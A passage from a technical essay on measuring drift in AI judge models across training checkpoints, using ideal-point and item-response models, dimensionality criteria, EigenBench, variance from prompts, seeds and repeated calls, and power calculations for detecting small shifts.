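
One reply is to estimate Δ from the data. The standard software for Martin and Quinn's model allows this, as MCMCpack's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Dynamic One Dimensional Item Response Theory Model* explains. The user supplies a prior equivalent to a chosen number of imaginary steps. For example, four steps whose squares add up to 0.4 amount to a weak guess that Δ is 0.1. By default, the program instead fixes Δ at 1. This is ten times the value Martin and Quinn used and results in very little smoothing.

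Votes can certainly be informative about how positions evolve. *pumBayes* (2025) fits a related model to the Supreme Court in which each position is the previous one multiplied by ρ, plus a random step. The estimate of ρ was 0.891, with a 95% interval from 0.863 to 0.905 that was much narrower than the prior. (A ρ below 1 pulls every position back towards zero, by about 11% per term here, and nothing in training would pull a checkpoint towards an arbitrary zero.)

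A single lineage of 20 checkpoints has only 19 steps, so it provides much less information about Δ than dozens of justices do. Even if we could observe those steps exactly, the 95% interval for Δ would run from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate. A single jump also distorts the estimate. If one step is 1 and the rest are 0, the average squared step is about 0.05, which is far too large for the other 18 steps and far too small for the jump. Estimating Δ therefore works best in a model with heavy-tailed steps or a separate variance at the boundaries.

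Martin and Quinn responded by varying Δ and checking which conclusions held. In the jump example, the conclusion about total movement holds, since even the filter with Δ at 0.001 shows 0.97 of that movement ten checkpoints after the jump. The apparent start and speed of the movement, however, depend heavily on Δ. If a laboratory reports results for Δ at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, readers can see which claims depend on the choice.

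The most direct alternative is to drop Δ and score each checkpoint separately. Voteview's *One Congress at a Time DW-NOMINATE (Nokken-Poole)* (2015) describes how Congress scholars do this in two stages. They first fit a model in which legislators never move, then hold its roll-call parameters fixed and estimate a new position for every legislator in every Congress. The weakness is in the first stage. If many legislators moved together, the roll-call parameters will have absorbed part of that movement.

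Frozen outside judges remove that weakness because their positions are in fact constant. A laboratory can estimate the anchors' parameters from the outside judges alone, then place each checkpoint on the resulting scale independently of its neighbours. A jump of 1 then appears in full at the checkpoint where it happens. The panel must be large enough to estimate the anchors' parameters precisely, and ten outside judges may be too few.

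The standard software, MCMCpack, is also not well suited to anchors, because it assigns every item to a single time period. This works for a court that never hears the same case twice, but if a laboratory enters an anchor once for each checkpoint, the program treats the copies as unrelated items. The user can restore the link by giving all the copies the same tight prior, based on the outside judges' verdicts. The results also vary slightly from run to run, according to Martin-Quinn Scores, the website that publishes the justices' scores each year, so very small movements need to be checked with a second run before anyone interprets them.

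Separate scores are noisier, but a laboratory can reduce the noise by asking more questions. Each checkpoint would need to answer about 800 items instead of 140 to match the steadiness that Δ = 0.001 gives for a judge that isn't moving. Running that many items on a language model usually costs little. Smoothing is more valuable when verdicts are scarce, for example when a vendor has withdrawn an old version and only a few dozen of its verdicts remain.

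## How many dimensions the map needs

The dynamic models above describe each checkpoint with one number. Describing a judge that becomes stricter about dangerous instructions and more lenient about copyright takes at least two. In an ideal-point model, a *dimension* is a pattern of disagreement that recurs across items, in which the same judges tend to take the same side. These patterns depend on which judges and items are in the data, so the same checkpoint can require one dimension in one study and three in another.

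In the first table of verdicts, one ordering fit every row except checkpoint 3's, which suggested a second dimension. If we delete the paywall reply, a single ordering fits every row, and checkpoint 3 looks identical to outside judge Q.

### How items and judges create dimensions

A panel's responses can only show disagreement on issues the test items cover. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges agreed fairly well on whether replies about violence were refusals, but much less on whether replies were culturally sensitive. A test set made up of refusals would hide most of that disagreement. Each judge was reasonably consistent with itself, so the disagreement isn't all noise and could form a separate dimension.

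Questionnaires given to language models show the same dependence on items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires written for people. One component explained 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores, and the next two explained 12.0% and 6.8%. If the 45 scores had been unrelated, the first component would have explained about 8% by chance.

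The component has little to do with the traits the questionnaires were written to measure. It partly reflects how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly how socially desirable its answers are. Models from the same company can score very differently on it. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34. Plisiecki and colleagues suspect that post-training creates the component and suggest testing this on saved checkpoints.

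Contreras, whose items describe behaviour typical of chatbots, found five factors instead: guardedness, verbosity, responsiveness, boldness and deference. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because Plisiecki and colleagues first reduced each questionnaire to its leading pattern, which discards smaller dimensions. In any case, a model has no single number of dimensions for both studies to find.

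The panel matters as much as the items, because a panel of only AI judges can't reveal where AI judges and people disagree. People and AI judges rated the same 300 responses for Contreras, and their ratings correlated at 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found that people and AI judges moderately agreed on the quality of summaries but differed on which cases were hard to judge. The gap was larger for factual consistency than for fluency or relevance.

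### Why the usual criteria disagree

Adding a dimension always lets a model fit its own data at least as well, so the share of variance explained can't show when to stop adding them. *Held-out prediction* is a stricter test, in which the researcher hides some verdicts, fits the model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the hidden ones. Information criteria approximate such a test, or penalise complexity directly, without hiding any data. They start from the *deviance*, a measure of misfit (lower is better) equal to −2 times the log of the probability the model assigns to the data.

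- **BIC** adds a charge for every parameter, equal to the logarithm of the number of observations.
- **DIC** is twice the average deviance over the posterior draws, minus the deviance at the average parameter values. The charge grows with how much the draws vary.
- **WAIC** estimates from the posterior how well the model would predict new votes, one vote at a time.

*Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (Lee, Kim and Jin, 2026) compared these criteria on 471 bills and 322 members of the South Korean National Assembly of 2004 to 2008.

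| Dimensions | BIC | DIC | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,845 | 37,913 | 39,483 |
| 2 | 62,896 | 34,504 | 36,680 |
| 3 | 71,284 | 33,432 | 36,454 |
| 4 | 79,889 | 32,577 | 36,203 |
| 5 | 88,506 | 31,734 | 35,925 |
| 6 | 97,144 | 30,912 | 35,731 |

BIC favours one dimension, while DIC and WAIC favour six or more. Lee and colleagues chose two because the second dimension lowered WAIC by 2,802 and each later dimension lowered it by less than 280.

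Each extra dimension adds 793 coordinates, one for every member and bill, and BIC adds a penalty of 9,460 for them. That is probably too much, because the coordinates aren't fully free when the model's prior pulls them towards zero. The DIC column seems to have the opposite problem. In every row, BIC minus DIC equals BIC's entire penalty, so the published DIC appears to be the misfit with no penalty, which would fall with each added dimension on almost any data. If so, AIC, an older criterion with a penalty of 2 per parameter, would also choose two dimensions. Its penalty for an extra dimension is 1,586, and the second dimension improves the fit by 3,409 but the third by only 1,073.

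Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis of each policy area with different numbers of dimensions, a check that may be more useful than any of these criteria. The results with three to six dimensions agreed with the results with two, but the one-dimensional results did not. A laboratory can likewise check whether its conclusion about a checkpoint still holds when it adds a dimension.

One dimension was not enough for this assembly. NOMINATE put the small, social democratic Democratic Labor Party on the far left and the governing Uri Party near the centre, but the Bayesian model put the Uri Party furthest left and moved the Democratic Labor Party to the right. With two dimensions, one axis separates the two big parties and the other separates the Democratic Labor Party from both.

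Held-out prediction can also mislead, because it compares whole models. On 19,556 hidden votes, Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional model was right 93.2% of the time and a two-dimensional Bayesian ideal-point model 80.4%. Both have two dimensions, but Lee and colleagues' model also gives each member an intercept, a general readiness to vote yes:

log-odds of yes = member's intercept + bill's intercept − γ × distance between member and bill,

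where γ sets how much distance matters. In effect, the member's intercept is a further dimension that affects every bill equally. For tracking an AI judge, that matters more than the gain in accuracy. If a checkpoint becomes stricter about everything, this model can record the change in the intercept and leave the checkpoint's place on the map unchanged. A laboratory using such a model has to plot the intercept too.

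### One dimension in courts and congresses

A one-dimensional model of voting in the US Congress is hard to improve on. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, report that such a model fits 98% of votes in the House of 2009–10. The votes it doesn't fit are concentrated among a few members. It fits only 80.0% of the votes of Ron Paul, a Republican who opposed foreign military involvement, and 83.3% of those of Baron Hill, a Democrat who strongly supported gun rights.

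Gerrish and Blei keep the single line but let each member shift along it by issue. A topic model, which infers subjects from the words of a text, estimates what share of each bill concerns each of 74 issues. A member's position on a bill is then

general position + Σ (share of the bill on an issue × the member's adjustment for that issue).

Suppose a judge has a general position of 0.2, with adjustments of +0.8 for locks and −1.2 for copyright. For a reply that is 70% about locks and 30% about copyright, the judge's position is 0.2 + 0.56 − 0.36, or 0.4. The prior keeps most adjustments close to zero, so the model departs from one dimension only where the votes support it.

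On hidden votes from the House of 2009–10, the typical probability the model gave to the actual vote rose only slightly, from about 92.6% to 92.7%. The gains mostly vanished when Gerrish and Blei shuffled the issue labels among the bills, so a bill's subject does carry some information. However, the adjustments helped most on procedural votes, such as motions to adjourn, and hardly at all on religion or military personnel, so much of what the one-dimensional model missed was party discipline over procedure.

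Lauderdale and Clark (2014), in *Scaling Politically Meaningful Dimensions Using Texts and Votes*, argue that a good one-dimensional fit is weak evidence that politics is simple. Yes-or-no votes contain limited information, and one or two dimensions usually predict them well enough that the votes can't support more. Lauderdale and Clark also use the text to identify the subject. They applied a topic model to the opinions in 4,321 divided Supreme Court decisions from 1949 to 2006 and estimated a separate position on each topic for each of 30 justices. A justice's position in a case is the average of these positions, weighted by how much of the text is on each topic. The judge above, at 1.0 on locks and −1.0 on copyright, would again be at 0.4 on the mixed reply.

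They tried 1 to 40 topics. DIC improved up to about 25 and then levelled off, and they chose 24, partly because further topics added little of substance. They say that there is no correct number of dimensions. The number worth estimating depends partly on how much data there is.

The extra positions changed which justice was pivotal. Sandra Day O'Connor was clearly to the left of Anthony Kennedy on about six topics and to his right on about four. A single scale would treat Samuel Alito's replacement of O'Connor as one shift to the right. On four issues where Lauderdale and Clark expected the Court to become more conservative, including abortion and the death penalty, liberal outcomes fell from 17 of 31 cases to 7 of 21. On four where they expected little change, including patents and securities regulation, liberal outcomes went from 16 of 29 to 17 of 25. The numbers are small and the cases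 also changed, but the direction of the results fits the topic-specific positions better than a single scale.

The method assumes that a topic's share of the text equals its weight in the decision, and that this weight is the same for every justice. A laboratory can avoid both assumptions by writing items that each raise one issue. Lauderdale and Clark point out that exam writers do this when they write separate mathematics and verbal sections. But if 140 items place a checkpoint precisely enough on one scale, five separate scales need about 700.

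### EigenBench as a map of judges

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed spatial model of AI judges. It aims to score how well models live up to a constitution, such as one for kindness, when no answer key exists. Two models answer the same prompt, often a question from Reddit. A third model, the judge, is given the constitution but not the identities of the models that answered. It comments on each answer, then picks the better one or declares a tie. Each comparison runs in both orders and counts as a tie if the judge's choice changes with the order.

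The statistical model gives each judge i a *lens* uᵢ and each judged model j a *disposition* vⱼ. Both are lists of d numbers. The disposition describes a model's answers on d aspects of the constitution, and the lens describes how much weight the judge gives each aspect. The log of a model's strength in the eyes of a judge is the inner product uᵢ·vⱼ, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. When the judge doesn't declare a tie, the odds that it prefers model j to model k are

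exp(uᵢ·(vⱼ − vₖ)).

Another parameter sets how often each judge declares a tie.

Suppose model j has disposition (0.8, 0.2) and model k has (0.3, 0.6). For a judge with lens (1, 0.5), the dot products are 0.9 for j and 0.6 for k, so the judge prefers j with odds of 1.35 to 1. For a judge with lens (0.5, 1), they are 0.6 and 0.75, so that judge prefers k.

Dimension counts from EigenBench and from an ideal-point model aren't interchangeable, because the two methods' dimensions don't correspond one for one. In EigenBench with d = 1, judges with positive lenses all rank the models in the same order and differ only in how decisive they are. No judge can prefer a moderately blunt answer to both a very blunt one and a very gentle one. An ideal-point model can describe a judge with that preference on a single line, using squared distance. In EigenBench's terms, the judge's lens is then (θ, 1) and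 the answer's disposition is (2y, −y²), where θ is the judge's ideal point and y is the answer's position, so EigenBench needs d = 2 to describe the same judge.

Chang and colleagues fitted a two-dimensional version to 20 historical personas played by Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a constitution for universal kindness. The judges' lenses formed an axis from secular (Richard Feynman and Lenin) to sacred (Pope Francis). Answers from the Martin Luther King persona ranked as the kindest, and those from the Lenin and Nietzsche personas as the least kind. Because one model played all 20 roles, the axis shows how prompts can change how a judge interprets "kindness". It might not appear among 20 different models with no persona.

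EigenBench chose the number of dimensions, d, by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicted held-out comparisons. The best d was often as large as the number of models, although d = 2 did nearly as well in small groups. With 37 models and 140,000 comparisons, prediction improved until d was about 30. There was enough data, nearly 3,800 comparisons per judge, to fit each judge's peculiarities almost separately, so this result doesn't show that kindness has 30 aspects. The Supreme Court and EigenBench results differ partly because of the amount of data, as Lauderdale and Clark's argument would predict.

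EigenBench then gives each model one score, a weighted average of how much each judge favours its answers. Judges whose own answers score well get more weight. The scores depend on which models are in the group. Grok 4 fell from 1501 to 1478 points when two other models joined. In a separate run with five models and five personas, Chang and colleagues attributed 79% of the variance in these scores to the persona and 21% to the model. The 79% includes differences in how the same persona affects each model, because their formula measures all the variation within each model. Both figures describe how the judges rated the models' answers, so they don't show how much of a judge's lens comes from the prompt.

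### Lenses from separate fits

Two fits of EigenBench can give the same judge very different lenses. If we double the first entry of every lens and halve the second, and do the reverse to every disposition, the lens (1, 0.5) becomes (2, 0.25). The dispositions become (0.4, 0.4) and (0.15, 1.2). The products are still 0.9 and 0.6, so every prediction is the same. In general, for any invertible matrix A, replacing u with Aᵀu and v with A⁻¹v gives

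(Aᵀu)·(A⁻¹v) = uᵀAA⁻¹v = u·v.

Ideal-point models leave the axes undetermined in the same way. Chang and colleagues prove a unique value only for u·(vⱼ − vₖ), the quantity that predicts a preference. Their fitting procedure starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data can produce different axes.

A laboratory that fits January's and June's checkpoints separately therefore can't subtract one lens from the other. It can instead fit both checkpoints together, as judges of answers from the same frozen models. Chang and colleagues used a similar arrangement for seven people, who judged answers without writing any. The laboratory can also compare predicted preferences. If the January checkpoint's predicted odds of preferring frozen model j's answers to frozen model k's are 1.35 to 1, and the June checkpoint's are 1 to 2 on the same prompts, the predicted preference has reversed, whatever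 axes each fit uses.

### A map made from one lineage

If a laboratory builds a map from 20 checkpoints of a single run, with no outside judges, the largest pattern of disagreement will usually be between early and late checkpoints. The first axis will then be the direction of training, so the judge is certain to move along it, and the movement has no meaning outside the run. Naming the axis "permissiveness" because late checkpoints approve more replies about locks would be a guess from a few items.

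Such an axis can appear even if training moves the model in no consistent direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that when every step of a long path in many dimensions is random, the first few principal components hold most of the variance and the path traces smooth, regular curves. For 20 checkpoints on such a path, the first component would hold about 61% of the variance and the second about 15%. The checkpoints would fall in order along the first axis, and plotting them on both axes would give an arch. A laboratory could easily mistake the arch for steady progress followed by a change of course.

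Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this result with the weights of real networks in training, and found that the variance was spread much as it is in a random walk with drift. The map uses verdicts rather than weights, and a few hundred yes-or-no items may not allow enough independent directions for the result to hold exactly. Still, a first axis that explains 60% of the variance is weak evidence of directed change. Simulating random walks with the same number of checkpoints and items would give a fairer baseline than zero.

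Different training runs can also move in a similar direction. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracked the predictions of networks with different architectures, sizes and training methods, and found that their paths lay close to the same low-dimensional surface. If AI judges behave similarly, the first axis of a map of several lineages may still be training progress.

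Outside judges give the map directions that don't depend on the run. If a checkpoint moves towards Q, a known strict judge, its verdicts have become more like Q's. But fitting ten outside judges together with 20 checkpoints may not be enough, because the checkpoints supply most of the rows and can still determine the first axis. Estimating the item parameters from the outside judges alone prevents this.

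The outside judges can still miss a movement if they all lie on one line. Suppose the items concern either locks or copyright, and every outside judge is equally permissive about both. A one-dimensional model fits this panel perfectly. Training then makes the checkpoint stricter about locks and more lenient about copyright. With β = 1.2 and cut points at 0 for both kinds of item, the results are:

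| | Position on locks | Position on copyright | Lock replies approved | Copyright replies approved | Position on the single scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | −0.5 | 73% | 27% | 0 |
| After | −0.5 | 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 0 |

The checkpoint has reversed its standards, but its position on the single scale and its overall approval rate are unchanged. A laboratory that plots only the position will miss the reversal, but it can detect the problem by checking how well the scale fits the data. At position 0, the single scale predicts 50% approval for both kinds of reply, and with 100 of each, the gap between 50 and 73 approvals is far too large to be chance.

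Adding an outside judge R that is permissive about locks and strict about copyright lets P, Q and R together fix a two-dimensional map, on which the checkpoint moves a distance of 1.4. A laboratory can find a judge like R by looking for a model that disagrees with both P and Q on whole groups of items, or make one by prompting a frozen model to apply different standards to the two subjects.

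## Telling drift from a changed instrument and from noise

A checkpoint's position on the map is an estimate. If a laboratory tested the same checkpoint twice, with fresh calls, a reworded prompt and new items, it would get two different positions. A difference between two checkpoints counts as drift only if it is larger than these retest differences and is a move along the scale.

### What to repeat

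Generalizability theory, a branch of test theory, splits the variance of a score into parts that come from the rater, the question, the occasion and their combinations. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies it to AI judges. Researchers estimate each part by repeating the measurement with only one thing changed. For a lineage, the repetitions are:

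| Source of a difference | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Random decoding | The same call, with nothing changed |
| Prompt wording | The same items, under several equivalent wordings |
| Answer order | Each comparison, with the two texts swapped |
| Sample of items | The test, with a fresh set of items |
| Passing quirks of one checkpoint | The test, on neighbouring checkpoints |
| Random seed of the run | The whole training run, with another seed |

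If no fresh items are available, the laboratory can use a bootstrap, which refits the model many times, each time on items drawn at random with replacement from the existing set. Different wordings must have the same meaning. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that a paraphrase with an added criterion is a different instrument.

Subtracting one checkpoint's position from the other's cancels anything that affects both equally and leaves only the effects that differ between them. These can be much larger than the average effect. In Messing's data, three AI judges rated 141 chatbot replies for safety under five wordings. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, because a wording that made one judge stricter could make another more lenient. Wording can affect two checkpoints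 differently in the same way, so it can change the distance between them even if it has almost no effect on average.

### Repeated calls and reworded prompts

Two judges can each prefer text A half the time, one by answering at random under every wording and the other by always preferring A under half of the wordings and B under the rest. With one call per wording, their records look the same. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) therefore gave six judges the same comparison under many wordings, in both orders and several times each, and collected over a million judgements.

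The largest source of disagreement depended on the judge. Random variation between identical calls accounted for about 76% of the disagreement for a Qwen model and 88% for GPT-OSS, while the order of the texts seemed to be the largest source for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Random calls also inflate estimates of the wording effect. If a judge has even odds on an item, four calls may split three to one under one wording and one to three under another by luck. Feng and colleagues measure the wording effect as the extra chance that two calls disagree because their wordings differ. With K wordings and R calls for each wording and order, luck inflates it by

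(K − 1)/(2KR) × the chance that two identical calls disagree.

At temperature 1, two identical calls to Qwen disagreed 35% of the time. With 48 wordings and four calls each, this noise inflated the estimated wording effect by 0.043, so only about 0.011 of the raw estimate of 0.055 was real. Correcting for this inflation requires at least two calls for every wording and order.

At temperature zero, identical calls to Qwen disagreed less than 1% of the time, but the corrected wording effect rose to 0.054. It rose because a judge at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer. If the judge would otherwise pick A with probability 0.55 under one wording and 0.45 under another, the two wordings produce opposite verdicts every time. Temperature zero also doesn't guarantee perfect repetition. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone caused accuracy to vary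 with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests smaller changes to the prompt, such as typos and synonyms. Its graded response model estimates the quality of each text and gives each version of the prompt its own discrimination and cut points. Seven judges scored summaries, conversations, chatbot replies and generated images, and the study computes two figures for every judge and criterion:

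- *Marginal reliability* is the share of the variance in estimated quality that isn't estimation error. It should be at least 0.7.
- *Prompt consistency* starts from texts that received the same score and measures how widely their estimated qualities spread. It then reports how much this spread varies between versions of the prompt, as a percentage of its average. Up to 10% is acceptable.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries, where the spread varied by 5% or 6%, but not for coherence, where it varied by 29%. For images, all the judges were highly reliable (0.80 to 0.96), but the spread varied by 16% to 132%. So a judge can rank images reliably under one prompt and still measure differently under another.

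More detailed instructions often reduced the variation. When GPT-4o rated how natural a conversation was, they cut it from 28% to 10%, and reasoning before scoring cut it to 1%. But for GPT-4o mini, adding reasoning to the detailed instructions raised the variation from 21% to 47%.

The consistency figure would not detect a uniform change in severity. If a rewording lowered every score by one point, the same texts would still share a score, and their spread would stay the same, but the cut points would shift. A laboratory that fits this model with checkpoints in place of wordings should therefore compare the cut points. If they all shift together, the judge has become stricter or more lenient, and if the discrimination falls, its scores separate texts less well.

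### How small a move 200 items can reveal

An item with β = 1 whose cut point lies at the judge's position gives Fisher information of 0.64, so 200 such items give 127. If the item parameters are known, the standard error of the judge's position is 1/√127, or 0.09. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is √2 times as large, or 0.125.

For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true move must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or 0.35. On these items, a move of that size would raise a judge's approval rate from 50% to 64%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) defines the minimum detectable difference as 1.96 standard errors, which would be 0.25 here. A true move of 0.25 would reach significance only half the time, since the estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

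Items whose cut points lie further away give less information:

| Cut points of the 200 items | Information per item | Standard error of one position | Move detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the judge's position | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 1 unit away | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Spread evenly up to 2 units either side | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 2 units away | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

Spreading the anchors over the range that a lineage might cross therefore loses fairly little precision, much less than bunching them around the judge's old position would lose if the judge moved two units away.

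The calculation also assumes that verdicts are independent once the position is known. Suppose the 200 items cover 40 topics with five replies each, and a checkpoint's errors on replies about the same topic have a correlation of 0.2. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, so the 200 items provide as much information as 111 independent ones, and the smallest detectable move rises from 0.35 to 0.47. A bootstrap that draws whole topics instead of single items accounts for this correlation.

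Correlation between the two checkpoints reduces the uncertainty in their difference, because a quirk they share on an item mostly cancels out. The laboratory should therefore draw the same items for both checkpoints in each round of the bootstrap and measure the spread of the difference. Combining two separate error bars would usually overstate the uncertainty.

### Passing quirks and training seeds

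Some changes between neighbouring checkpoints are real but don't last. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured them on benchmarks with right answers. Over the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters, accuracy on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 percentage points.

They also trained 20 models of this size, ten with different starting weights and ten with the training data in a different order. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between a run's final checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. We can therefore use a run's final checkpoints to find unreliable benchmarks without training more models. But the correlation doesn't mean the two kinds of variation are equally large, so we can't use neighbouring checkpoints to estimate how far another run would have ended from this one.

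Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would suit a larger model better. Averaging each model's last few checkpoints raised the share of correct predictions, based on the average over 30 benchmarks, from 68.9% to 71.3%. Replacing right-or-wrong scores with a measure based on the probability of the correct answer had a larger effect, raising the signal-to-noise ratio of the 30-benchmark average from 10.0 to 31.5. A laboratory that has its judge's weights can likewise record the probability of a yes instead of only the verdict.

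Differences between training runs can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, compared with the usual margin of error of 3.4 points for a test of that size. On logic questions, one change of seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled true from 85% to 17%. It answered "unknown" instead, and its answers on the other kinds of statement stayed the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos attribute this to a shift in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability, so a change of seed alone can produce the kind of threshold change that drift studies look for.

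In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five runs with different seeds gave a small Llama model harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82.

The most relevant evidence for AI judges comes from Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*. They trained ten reward models under identical conditions and had them score the same replies from 1 to 20. They then compared the variance of the scores for one reply with the variance of the difference in scores between a good and a bad reply. Taking the difference removes any constant offset between models.

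| Type of prompt | Variance of one reply's score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Harder chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

The ten models disagreed much more about the absolute score of a reply than about which of two replies was better and by how much. The decisions of a judge that approves every reply above a fixed score would therefore depend more on its training seed than those of a judge that compares two replies.

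Repeating only the last stage of training also underestimates the variation. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models agreed substantially less on unfamiliar data when their base models came from different pretraining seeds.

### Directed drift and random wandering

Whether a study needs training runs with different seeds depends on its claim. If a laboratory wants to know whether its judge is stricter than it was in January, one run is enough, because that run produced the only judge in use and a change affects users just as much if it happened by chance. But if the claim is that preference optimisation makes judges stricter, a single run is a sample of one, however many checkpoints it has, because random variation in training could also have made the judge stricter.

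Suppose judges from five runs become stricter by an average of 0.4 during this stage, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the average is 0.13, so the average is 3.0 standard errors from zero, just above the 2.78 needed for significance with five runs. With three runs and the same average and standard deviation, it would be only 2.3 standard errors from zero, well short of the 4.30 needed.

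The variance of the average move D is approximately

Var(D) = V_run/R + V_prompt/P + V_item/I + V_call/(R × I × P × C)

for R runs, P wordings, I items and C calls per combination. Each V is the variance of the difference between two checkpoints that comes from one source. (V_run includes quirks of the two checkpoints.) More items shrink only the last two terms. Suppose the move varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs and 0.2 between wordings, and that items and calls together contribute the error of 0.125 calculated above for 200 items:

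| Design | Error for this judge's move | Error for the training's typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 1 wording, 200 items | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 1 run, 1 wording, 2,000 items | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1 run, 4 wordings, 200 items | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 5 runs, 4 wordings, 200 items | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Adding three wordings reduces the error more than adding 1,800 items does. A laboratory that always uses the same prompt, and makes claims only about that prompt, can leave out the wording term, which brings its error for this judge back to 0.125.

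### Origin, order and resolution

A difference can be far larger than all this noise and still not be a move along the scale. Zhang and Yang studied such cases by describing a judge's score as

score = g(w·z + b).

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of a text on several criteria, such as soundness and novelty, and w is the weight of each criterion. The offset b raises or lowers the total, and g converts the total into a score. A new version of a judge can differ in three ways:

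- If only b changes, the *origin* has moved. Every text gains or loses the same amount before the conversion to a score, and the order of the texts stays the same.
- If the relative weights in w change, the *order* changes, and some pairs of texts swap places.
- If g becomes nearly flat, the judge loses *resolution*. It still assesses texts differently but gives them all much the same score.

No formula can convert old overall scores into new ones when the relative weights of the criteria change. Suppose one proposal scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another scores 4 and 8. With equal weights, both get 6 overall. If the weights become 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, they get 6.8 and 5.2, but a formula that used only the old overall score would give both proposals the same new score.

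Zhang and Yang compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of machine-learning research proposals. They fixed the weights, the prompts and most of the analysis before seeing any scores. The judges scored 48 anchors, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed, and a separate pool of 220 proposals (300 for Mistral). The table expresses shifts in units of the scores' standard deviation. Rank agreement is measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

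| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Shift on pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Gap between sound and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank agreement, older version with itself | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Rank agreement, newer version with itself | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
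| Rank agreement between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Main change | Origin | Order | Resolution |

The shifts contradict the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Anchors can also give the wrong size for a shift. Their estimate was too large for Gemma, whose shift on the pool was too small to distinguish from zero. In a later test of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, their estimate was too small, showing a shift of 0.45 towards strictness compared with 0.73 on the pool.

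The *test-retest floor* is a version's agreement with itself. Qwen 3.5 reached a τ of only 0.70 when it scored the same proposals twice, so the τ of 0.61 between the two Qwen versions is a smaller drop than it would seem without the floor. For ordinary correlations, noise alone would lower the agreement between two versions to the geometric mean of their agreement with themselves. The same rule, which is only approximate for τ, gives 0.69 for Qwen, 0.76 for Gemma and 0.51 for Mistral. All three pairs fell below these values, Qwen only slightly and Gemma clearly. Much of Mistral's low agreement comes from the older version, which was very inconsistent with itself.

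Zhang and Yang also report turnover in the top 30% beyond what noise would cause of 12, 35 and 14 percentage points for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. These figures don't match the total turnover in their main results, which would give about 11, 22 and 39 points, so the rank agreements are safer evidence.

### Gemma's reversal and the failure of recalibration

The average score on the pool changed little from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 because shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Zhang and Yang divided the proposals into thirds by human reviewers' overall scores. Gemma 4 was 0.80 stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third, 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest.

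A single severity value can't describe that pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that the order changed. A judge that kept the same order but spread its scores more widely would also mark weak proposals down and strong ones up, and Gemma 4 did separate sound from flawed anchors much better. The low rank agreement and the failure of recalibration are stronger evidence that the order changed.

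To recalibrate, Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line, new score = γ × old score + δ, to 24 anchors. They required the line to remove two thirds of the average gap on other proposals, but it made the gap 15% larger for Qwen and more than 13 times larger for Gemma. Gemma 3 had given all the anchors scores between 6 and 8, too narrow a range to determine the slope. When they fitted the line to 80 random proposals from the pool instead, it typically removed 81% of Qwen's gap, but it met the requirement for Gemma in only 23% of attempts.

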